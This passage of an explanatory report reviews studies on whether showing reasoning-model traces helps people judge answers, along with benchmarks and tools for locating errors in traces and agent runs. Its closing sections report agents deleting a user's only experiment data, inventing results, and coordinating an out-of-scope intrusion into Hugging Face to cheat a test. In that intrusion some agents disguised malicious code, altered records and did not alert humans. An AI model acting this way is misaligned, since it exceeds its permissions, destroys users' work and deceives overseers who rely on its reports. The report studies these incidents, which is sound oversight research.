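A student model may also get worse at subjects its teacher is weak in. QwQ-32B-Preview was strong in mathematics but scored only 19.1% on school mathematics in several languages. The Qwen student from the corrupted-trace experiments started at 42.3% and scored between 30.1% and 33.0% after training on QwQ's correct traces. It kept much more of its ability to follow instructions, although QwQ was weak at that too. Li and colleagues also trained students on R1's traces, and their multilingual scores fell to between 33.7% and 38.7%. Some of the damage may therefore come from training on a narrow set of mathematics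 and programming problems, regardless of the teacher.

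## Whether reading a trace helps people judge when to trust an answer

People found R1's traces hard to read, but such a trace may still contain a line that shows the answer is wrong. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested whether people use these lines, mostly by showing them right and wrong answers with different amounts of reasoning.

Their results depend heavily on what they measured. Some measured stated trust, or how much people said they trusted a system. Others measured how often people accepted its answers. A display can raise both without making trust any better calibrated. If people who read the reasoning in the shop-price example accept more answers but accept 60.50 as readily as 66, they have not become better at judging which price is correct.

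People's stated trust in a chatbot is easy to shift. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people describe a bad habit or a difficult feeling to a chatbot. For some, the chatbot displayed a "thinking" message for five seconds before giving its advice. In one version it promised evidence-based strategies and insights from psychology, and in another it promised empathy and a safe environment. The advice came from the same prompt in every group. People found the chatbot trustworthy and competent with the first message, warm with the second, and unengaging with no message. Neither message contained any reasoning about the person's problem, so the messages gave people no grounds to trust the advice more.

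Earlier research on explanations had already given reasons to doubt that traces help. Palod and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with explanations written by language models, although people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the model cited sources. A 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues found that even justifications with no content can affect trust. None of these studies tested the traces of reasoning models.

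### Measuring calibration

False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, requires only a yes or no to each answer. Two other measures use confidence ratings. Calibration bias is a person's average confidence minus the share of questions they got right, so a positive value means overconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and the outcome:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

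Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, from 0 to 1, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people each answer five questions and get three right.

| Person | Confidence in the three right answers | Confidence in the two wrong answers | Calibration bias | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% | +0.20 | 0.28 |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
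| Cleo | 90% | 30% | +0.06 | 0.04 |

Ana's Brier score is (3 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 5 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by stating 50% confidence every time. Ben has no calibration bias, but he can't tell which of his answers are wrong. Cleo is slightly overconfident on average, but she can tell which of her answers are likely to be wrong, which improves her Brier score.

### Answer only, summary or full trace

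Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, made the most direct comparison of the displays that developers use. They had 559 people in the United States each solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI chat window beside the questions. One group saw only the model's answers, another saw a reasoning summary with each answer, and a third saw the full trace first and could then press a button to reveal the answer.

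The models answered five of the ten problems correctly, so a person who copied every answer would score five. Participants rated their confidence after each problem and estimated their total score at the end.

| Measure | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
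| Average confidence | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Calibration bias | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.222 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Stated trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Both kinds of reasoning raised stated trust by about 0.2 points, but neither helped people solve more problems. The group with full traces solved 0.72 fewer problems than the group with answers alone. The researchers had wrongly predicted that any trace would improve scores and that summaries would give people the most accurate view of their own performance.

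In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, people who saw full traces scored lower than people who saw only answers, but their average confidence and estimated scores were almost the same. Calibration bias was 0.076 higher with full traces, and the lower scores accounted for 0.072 of that increase. Fernandes and colleagues write that traces, especially full ones, inflate people's confidence in their own performance, but their figures suggest that people mainly failed to notice they were doing worse.

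No group judged its own answers well. All three Brier scores were above 0.25, so participants would have done better on this measure by stating 50% confidence every time. They were more confident when right than when wrong, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

It is hard to say why the full-trace group did worse, because its display differed in more than length. The other two groups used GPT-5, whose raw traces OpenAI hides, so the researchers used the open-weight gpt-oss-20b for full traces. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models may still have written differently and made different kinds of mistakes. Only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would make the lower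 score more surprising. That is plausible, but some people may also have misread the trace and answered without looking at the model's answer.

Comparing summaries with answers alone avoids both flaws, since GPT-5 produced the summaries and the answers, and neither group had a button. The group shown only answers scored 0.07 problems higher, with a standard error of about 0.15, so any real benefit from summaries on these problems is unlikely to be much more than 0.2 problems out of ten.

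Participants' comments give some idea of how they used the reasoning. With full traces, 35% relied mainly on the model for answers, 31% used the trace to guide them through the problem, and 21% worked out an answer before comparing it with the model's reasoning. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and one person asked the model to "dumb it down". With summaries, 27.5% relied mainly on the model and 28.6% compared its reasoning with their own. The difference in the share relying on the model is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

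Overestimation was also greater among people who found the interaction interesting and exciting. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that this enjoyment, more than trust, explains how traces distort people's view of their own performance. But enjoyment and trust were closely correlated, and the experiment did not vary either one separately. The researchers suggest asking users for their own tentative answer while the model is still working, though the experiment did not test this.

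### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people solved problems with a model's help, which depends on both their own ability and their judgement of the model. Palod and colleagues tried to isolate the judgement. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, and recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

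There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only R1's final answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with reasons for and against it. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements.

| Display | Accepted per 100 right answers | Accepted per 100 wrong answers | Difference | False trust |
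|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 40.9% |

For the full trace, false trust is 54 / (75 + 54) = 41.9%.

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read traces accepted nearly 15 more of every 100 right answers than people who saw only the solution, but no more of the wrong ones. False trust fell from 47.3% to 41.9%. These results fit poorly with their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong. That description suits one-sided explanations somewhat better, since these raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though not equally.

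Two-sided explanations led participants to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Summaries did too, though to a lesser extent, but the researchers credit only two-sided explanations with both effects. Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust in the solution-only group to participants knowing too little to judge an answer on its own. Many people who use a model that hides its reasoning also know too little to do this, so the solution-only group is the right comparison when deciding whether to show traces.

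However, the data are too limited to establish a benefit. A rate p based on n judgements has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 5 points here, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 7 points. The increase in right answers accepted with traces is 2.2 standard errors, which would be fairly good evidence if it were the only comparison. A better test of judgement is the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which grew from 6.2 to 21.0 points with traces. That growth is about 1.5 standard errors, and the fall in false trust is less than one standard error.

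Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the judgements were independent, when each person made eight of them and four of the questions were the same for everyone. An experiment would need more than 80 people in each group to have a good chance of confirming an effect of this size. For now, the results weakly suggest that traces help people judge answers they can't check, and give no real evidence that traces make them worse at it.

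### Why the two experiments may disagree

People could attempt the logic problems without specialist knowledge, so reading a long trace may have replaced useful thinking of their own. Most participants in the exam experiment had less useful thinking of their own for a trace to replace. Palod and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with each problem, and the answers fit this explanation.

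| Familiarity with the problem | Correct judgements, solution only | Correct judgements, full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% |

People who couldn't solve a problem made the most correct judgements when they saw the full trace, and their rate of false trust was also lowest then, at 43.9%. Those who already knew the answer did better without the trace. These subgroups are small and people weren't randomly assigned to them, so the pattern needs to be tested in a new experiment.

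Readers also seem to put too much weight on whether a trace feels helpful. They accepted R1's answer 86.7% of the time when they said the trace had helped them understand how R1 reached it, but only 35.6% of the time when they said it hadn't. The published rates imply that R1 was right in about 55% of the first set of cases and 44% of the second. If that difference is real, a trace that seems unhelpful is a weak warning sign that readers treated as a strong one.

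R1 was right half the time only because the researchers selected the questions that way. A more accurate model would lower the false-trust rates even if people behaved as before. If it got 90 of every 100 answers right, trace readers would accept 67.5 right answers and 5.4 wrong ones, so false trust would be only 7.4%. But they would also reject 22.5 right answers, making 27.9 mistakes in total, compared with 10 if they accepted everything. People would presumably accept more answers as they got used to a better model, but it isn't known whether they would still notice its rarer errors.

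### Arguments for and against an answer

Readers told right answers from wrong ones about as well with two-sided explanations as with full traces, but the two-sided explanations made them more cautious, so they accepted fewer wrong answers and also fewer right ones. This caution is useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a drug dose, but less so when checking a rejected answer takes a long time. Readers accepted 46.9 wrong answers per 100 with two-sided explanations and 54.0 with full traces, a difference of only about one standard error, so even this contrast is uncertain.

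The researchers produced these explanations by giving another model, DeepSeek V3, the question and R1's answer. They asked it for up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong. V3 did not need R1's trace, so a company could offer two-sided explanations without disclosing any traces, and users could ask a second model for such explanations themselves.

The case against an answer isn't always a sign that the answer is wrong. In an example from the study, R1 evaluated an integral correctly. V3's reasons for doubt were mostly mistakes that someone could make on such a problem, such as a wrong sign, with no indication that R1 had made any of them. For the shop-price problem, the case against 60.50 could point out that 25% of 80 is 20, which a reader can confirm at once. The case against 66 might warn that the model could have applied the tax before the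 discount, which sounds worrying but doesn't change the price.

In 83.0% of cases, readers called the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for two-sided explanations and 56.5% for the actual traces. V3 also wrote the one-sided explanations, having seen only R1's answer. A company that chose what to display by asking users what they found helpful would choose the type of explanation that led people to accept the most wrong answers.

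### Making the reasoning easier to check

A tidier format should help people use a trace well if length and disorder are what stop them. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model write its reasoning as self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it used. The experiment compared this format with ordinary step-by-step text by having 80 people each check two right and two wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems.

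People rated the structured version easier to use than ordinary text (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But people with the structured version judged 62% of solutions correctly, compared with 68% for those with ordinary text, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 13 of the 37 people with the structured version correctly recognised a mistake at least once, against 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefit of structure, since the self-contained steps made the text about three times as long.

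People may also misunderstand how the parts of a trace fit together. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether 80 people could tell which parts of a model's reasoning text causally depended on others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Even when a large majority agreed on an answer, it was right only 40% of the time. This result is more relevant to using traces as explanations than to using them to catch errors, since readers can check a step on its own.

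### Trust follows the verdict

People may also read reasoning less critically when they agree with its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning came from GPT-4V, an ordinary model prompted to explain itself in steps, rather than from the raw traces of a reasoning model. The researchers left some of the texts intact and altered the others by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

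Half of the verdicts matched the human annotators' label for the situation, and half contradicted it. Participants said whether they saw an error in the reasoning, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error (verdict matched label) | Reported an error (verdict contradicted label) | Trust, 1 to 7 (matched) | Trust, 1 to 7 (contradicted) |
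|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

The verdict affected people's trust more than the reasoning did. They put more trust in self-contradictory reasoning whose verdict matched the label than in sound reasoning whose verdict contradicted it. Across the whole experiment, trust and agreement with the verdict correlated at 0.82. Relying on agreement is partly reasonable for moral questions, because someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has good reason not to want more like it. Agreement would be a poor guide when the reader has no idea what the right answer is.

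People who probably disagreed with the verdict were also much more likely to report errors, including in reasoning that had none, but they were hardly better at finding real ones. For contradictions, subtracting the false alarms leaves 51 points when the verdict matched the label and 55 when it didn't. For invented details, it leaves 47 and 51.

The case for showing traces assumes that readers can spot an unsound step and will trust the answer less when they do. In this study, people who noticed a fault did trust the answer less, rating their trust at 1.99 on average. Those who missed one gave 3.12, almost the same as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). But readers often failed to notice faults, and only 39.4% reported an error when a step was missing, compared with 69.0% for contradictions and 66.3% for invented details.

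Missing steps were also by far the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined unedited reasoning from six models, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts. Some of these gaps may be harmless, because readers can fill in obvious steps themselves. But the finding raises a concern about reasoning summaries, which leave out parts of the reasoning by design.

People reported fewer errors when the wording was confident. They reported errors in 40.5% of texts with phrases such as "without doubt", compared with 47.0% of neutral texts and 50.4% of texts with words such as "might". These averages seem to include texts without errors, so confident wording may also have prevented some false alarms. The wording had no clear effect on how much trust people reported, so a survey about trust would not have detected this change.

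### When the reader knows more than the model

A user often has information that the model lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment on this situation. The 752 participants played hiring managers and earned a small payment for each correct decision. They made their own decision about each candidate, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and then decided again.

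In the first 20 rounds, both the participant and the model had a candidate's scores for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them the model did not have this score. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also read one or three reasons for it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra human information | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
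|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who had information the model lacked should have overruled it more often. They did, but less so when they had read its reasoning, so they gained less from the extra information. The effect was modest and about the same size whether the model gave one reason or three. Part of the smaller gain may also come from a higher starting point, because seeing the reasoning slightly improved decisions when people and the model had the same information.

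Although the title refers to revealing AI reasoning, the displayed text was a model's rewrite of the raw traces, which the researchers judged too long to read. They asked for three reasons supporting the decision in the longer version and barred phrases like "difficult to decide" from the short one. A raw trace might have included hesitation and second thoughts that would make a reader cautious, so the result is stronger evidence against one-sided summaries than against full traces.

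### Who benefits, and on which tasks

The more favourable studies mostly involve tasks where the reasoning gives people something concrete to use. In *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display on the Effective Use of LLM-based Analytics* (Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche, 2025), 84 people used an AI assistant to analyse data. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning got a more faithful picture of what the data represented, and the results suggested that seeing the reasoning indirectly improved their performance on the task. In this kind of work, users can compare the steps with the question they meant to ask, much as the Gemini developers did when they looked for misread instructions.

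Letting people choose when to see an explanation may also help. *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants* (Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch, 2025) compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones people opened on request. In an experiment with 96 people, opening explanations on request reduced unnecessary mental effort, and this reduction was linked to higher trust and better performance. The result supports the switch that Gemini users asked for in 2025, which would hide the reasoning until someone needs it.

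*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a much larger benefit, but its study was much smaller. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether to trust other parties, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. But people who simply follow a model that is usually right will also become more accurate and more confident. To show that the explanations improved the volunteers' judgement, the study would have to report separately how they responded when the model was wrong.

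There is no good evidence that summaries or full traces help ordinary users make better decisions about problems they could attempt themselves, and full traces may hinder them. The exam experiment suggests that people facing problems beyond their ability are the most likely to benefit from a full trace, but a two-sided explanation might help them as much. Summaries are easier to use, but they seem to increase trust without improving performance, at least on logic problems.

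The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these experiments asked professionals to judge real cases from their own field. More than half of the participants in the hiring experiment had some hiring experience, but they were working with invented scores. Chen, Gao and Liang think expertise could either help or hurt. Doctors might rely on their own knowledge and resist a bad recommendation, or they might be more easily persuaded by reasoning in the language of their profession. An experiment like the one by Palod and colleagues, with enough doctors judging diagnoses to measure the difference, would test the medical example that advocates of showing the full reasoning often have in mind.

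## Finding the wrong step in a trace

A trace helps a developer repair a wrong answer only if someone can find the mistake in it. Researchers usually number the steps from zero, so in the shop-price trace that ends in 60.50, the mistake about 25% of 80 is step 1, and error localisation should return 1. Looking only for the first error avoids disputes about whether the later steps, which build on it, are errors too. If every step is right, the result should be −1. The reasoning summary would also get −1, since it leaves out the wrong number.

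Reasoning models make the wrong step harder to find because they often correct themselves. Suppose the model had written "Wait, 25% of 80 is 20" after step 1 and reached the correct discounted price of 60, but had then calculated the 10% tax on the original price, for a total of 68. The first wrong step would still be the 25% error, but the model corrected it, so it didn't affect the total. The developer needs to find the tax step.

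Many wrong steps don't keep a model from reaching the right answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a wrong step in 3.5% of correctly answered grade-school problems and 51.8% of correctly answered problems in its hardest set. But a model that writes "Wait" in its trace hasn't necessarily repaired anything. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), people reviewed the traces of early reasoning models and found about 67.8% of the models' reflections on their own work useless.

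### Errors in mathematics and other reasoning

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written by twelve open-weight models. Experts marked the first error in each one. A model acting as judge then has to name the same step, or return −1 for a sound solution. Its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of faulty solutions in which it names the exact step and b is the share of sound solutions that it clears. A judge that clears everything scores 0, because a is 0. One that finds 60% of the errors and clears 90% of the sound solutions scores 72%.

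OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 87.9%, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. The five public process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested averaged only between 26.6% and 42.1%, even though such models are trained specifically to score individual steps. Almost every judge did worse as the problems got harder. GPT-4o fell from 79.2% on grade-school problems to 53.5% on the hardest set.

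The ProcessBench solutions averaged five to nine steps, much shorter than a reasoning model's trace. For DeltaBench, He and colleagues collected 1,236 real traces from DeepSeek's R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, covering mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces averaged 4,418 tokens in about 16 sections, and the judge had to find every section with an error.

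The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of the faulty sections (its recall), but only 37% of the sections it flagged were really faulty (its precision). Reasoning models had no advantage this time, and o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o-mini. Judges found calculation errors most easily and strategy errors least easily, and they did worse on longer traces. R1's score was 36% lower when it judged its own traces than when it judged those of other models, which is a reason not to rely on a model to audit itself.

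Newer models do much better, at least in mathematics. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. The score combines the share of wrong steps the judge flags with the share of correct steps it does not flag. GPT-5.4 reached 83.9% with the researchers' own prompt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5%. Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

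Several weaker judges can make up for some of these misses. In the "jury" that Wang, Singh and colleagues propose, each model first lists the errors it sees independently. Another model then merges the lists or moderates a debate about them. Three copies of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b beat Opus, Sonnet and Gemini by up to 12 points, at 8% to 16% of the cost of using Opus. The same figures put them slightly behind GPT-5.4.

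A model is more likely to correct a faulty solution if it is told what is wrong as well as where. The same researchers had a model retry competition problems after 877 attempts in which the jury had found a fault. It succeeded 71.2% of the time when told which steps were wrong, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong with them and how serious it was.

### Tracing a failed agent run to one step

An agent's run is a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, such as a plan to edit a file, the edit itself and the resulting error message. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if it met three conditions:

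- The agent committed itself to something, so merely reading a file did not count.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
- The step led away from any path that could still solve the task.

The researchers made a benchmark called TRAVERSE from these runs and tested six leading models as judges on it. All six scored poorly compared with the best results on earlier benchmarks.

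| Benchmark | Material | What the judge must find | Best score by a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Mathematics solutions, about 5 to 9 steps | First wrong step | 87.9% (o1-mini) |
| DeltaBench | Reasoning traces, about 16 sections | Every wrong section | 40.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Hard2Verify | Competition solutions, about 9 steps | Every wrong step | 85.8% (GPT-5) |
| TRAVERSE, software | Agent runs, about 28 steps | First mistake | 26.8% |
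| TRAVERSE, computer use | Agent runs, about 33 steps | First mistake | 32.3% |

The scoring formulas differ, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The TRAVERSE judges included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. There appear to be no published results yet for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on these benchmarks. The judges did better than random guessing, which would find the right step in only 3% or 4% of runs this long, so the text gave them some useful information. But a developer who relied on the best judge would start debugging at the wrong step more than two thirds of the time.

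The wrong step is harder to find in long runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that judges identified the first error 10.79 to 21.67 percentage points less often on the longest quarter of runs. Finding the step where a failure occurred is also harder than finding the agent responsible. *FALAT* (2026) presents a method that searches along the dependencies between steps. It identified the responsible agent in 73.0% of one set of failed runs, but the exact step in only 29.1%.

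A high score on such a benchmark can also be misleading. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which covers AI systems doing scientific work, 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first step, so a program that always answered "step 0" would score 68.1% without reading the traces.

The first mistake matters in these runs because agents often fail to recover from it. They solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed it. Software agents tended not to notice their mistakes but often recovered anyway, because feedback from the environment exposed them. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but stayed stuck. After a wrong step, the next step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The most common mistakes were invalid actions, but these mostly resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning, so a developer who fixes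 only the visible failure will often leave its cause in place.

Judges can improve with training. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on their labelled runs, and it located mistakes better than the six much larger judges. When Scout chose the best of several attempts by an agent, the agent's success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair.

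This is good evidence that detailed records of a run are useful, but weaker evidence for revealing hidden traces. Many of the runs came from closed models such as Claude and GPT, so at least some of the recorded "thoughts" were presumably text the agents wrote openly. The records also included every action and its result, which a developer can log without seeing the hidden reasoning.

### How well people find errors

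Benchmarks use human labels as the answer key, so they measure agreement with human judgment rather than correctness. The experts who labelled ProcessBench had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated when working without help, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the correct answers and reference solutions. Among the faulty solutions included in the benchmark, the first three experts all chose the same step for 66.7% of the grade-school problems and 47.8% of the hardest ones. They agreed far more often when a solution was sound.

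ProcessBench leaves out about 30% of the solutions considered for it, mostly because no three of up to five experts could agree on them. Those solutions were probably among the hardest to judge, so the benchmark is easier than the real task.

Annotators agreed more on agent runs. The TRAVERSE annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for the position of the first mistake, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The narrow definition of a mistake and the error messages in the record may have helped.

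Researchers can plant an error themselves instead of relying on human judgement to locate one. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed agent runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. They therefore know where each error is, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

These findings are weak evidence about ordinary users, who have no reference solution and no training in annotation. In the trust studies, readers often overlooked flawed steps, especially when the flaw was a missing step.

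Even a careful reader who checks every calculation would miss some errors. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial school problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had correct grammar and arithmetic but used a quantity that the calculation didn't call for. This is like taking the price of a coat from the label on a pair of boots that also costs 80. Only someone who compares the trace with the question will notice the error.

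### An interface for inspecting traces

If traces are too long and tangled to read from top to bottom, software could direct people to the suspicious parts. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe such a tool, ReasonDiag, in *When the Chain Breaks*. Before building it, they surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, giving them a trace with errors and asking them to follow the reasoning, find the wrong steps and explain them.

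The nine participants looked for errors in different ways. Some began with the model's plan, others with its main assumptions, and one focused on places where the model repeated itself. Several complained about the trace's length, and four said they could not connect conclusions to the premises behind them, especially when the model had revised an earlier step. They checked facts in a browser or against what they already knew.

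ReasonDiag splits the trace into sentences and sets aside those that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach". A language model then identifies the earlier sentences that each remaining sentence depends on. For factual claims, the tool searches the web for supporting and contrary evidence. For logical steps, it translates the sentence and its premises into formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together.

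In the shop-price trace, "25% of 80 is 25" should fail this test. The next step, 80 − 25 = 55, should pass because it follows from its premises. ReasonDiag would colour it green but outline it in red to show that it rests on an earlier error. Users can follow the red links back to the original error. They can also view the whole trace as a line of dots with arcs between related steps, read short descriptions of each part, or open the original text.

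The researchers tested ReasonDiag's error detection on 13 traces from DeltaBench, in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. They compared ReasonDiag, which used GPT-5, with GPT-5 given two simpler prompts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5, prompt from BIG-Bench | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5, prompt adapted from DeltaBench | 0.051 | 0.041 | 0.044 |

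At these rates, a trace with 10 wrong sentences would get about 26 flags, of which 8 would be correct. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues accept the false alarms because a user can dismiss a wrong flag but must search the whole trace to find an error the tool missed. This is reasonable if flags are quick to check. Nearly half of the false alarms came from earlier mistakes in the tool's own analysis. When it wrongly flagged an early sentence, it often flagged many later ones too.

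Sixteen people then tried ReasonDiag on two traces in sessions of about 50 minutes. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.06 for diagnosing errors. In a 97-step trace, one mathematics student followed the red links back from the final answer to a subtraction in which the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands but did not reduce that digit.

The participants liked ReasonDiag, though some said that the links became unreadable when many steps depended on one. The study had no group reading plain text, so it can't show whether the tool helped people find more errors or find them faster. Schröppel's experiment did have a plain-text group, and its clickable steps were popular but didn't improve people's judgements. Without a similar comparison, ReasonDiag's high ratings are weak evidence that it helps people find errors.

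### Faults that the outputs did not reveal

In the second ReasonDiag trace, R1 had to find a baseball statistic from 1977. Early on, it gave figures with remarks such as "but I'm not sure". Later it repeated them as established facts without checking them, and it dropped a promising candidate without making the necessary comparison. A user who saw only the answer would have had no sign that it rested on a guess. The developers who had read Gemini's raw thoughts described finding similar problems.

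An agent's actions can matter as well as its final answer. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find. It finished the task and the benchmark scored the run as solved, but the folder held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. Another agent invented a result it should have computed, and its run also passed. The list of commands might have been enough to catch the deletion, but the agent's written reasoning helps establish whether it was careless or deliberate.

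The largest published case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had accidentally been given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spend six days at the company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could question OpenAI's staff and ask for more data, but they could not run the main model involved or search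 OpenAI's systems themselves.

The messages alone showed that the agents were coordinating an attack, and the traces added their stated reasons. Most of the agents wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, while fewer wanted to steal solutions. Many also recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another noted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its peers were doing it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

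A summary could easily have left out that the agent knew it had no permission. "Looked for information about the scoring system and joined a shared project", for example, would be accurate without mentioning it. METR saw a similar omission when it used AI models to analyse the transcripts. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Nobody has compared the raw traces with the summaries that OpenAI gives its customers, so we can only guess how much those summaries would have left out.

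Partial access also caused mistakes. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators thought from these that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned from the larger set that it was an agent's name, and they revised much of their report.

Puduppully and colleagues cite METR's investigation as an example of people reading traces as records of how a model reasons, an assumption their own results cast doubt on. Some of METR's conclusions don't depend on this assumption, because the agents' messages and actions also support them. The conclusions about motives do, and they also rest on labels that an AI model assigned and that METR had little time to check. Agents had also altered small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, so even a full transcript may not be entirely accurate.

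Outsiders can't settle these questions by reading the traces. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, fewer than a third of those in METR's private report, and METR paraphrased others. Still, the investigation is an example of the restricted access that some advocates of openness propose, because the public could read its findings without competitors getting the traces.

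### What it costs to read traces

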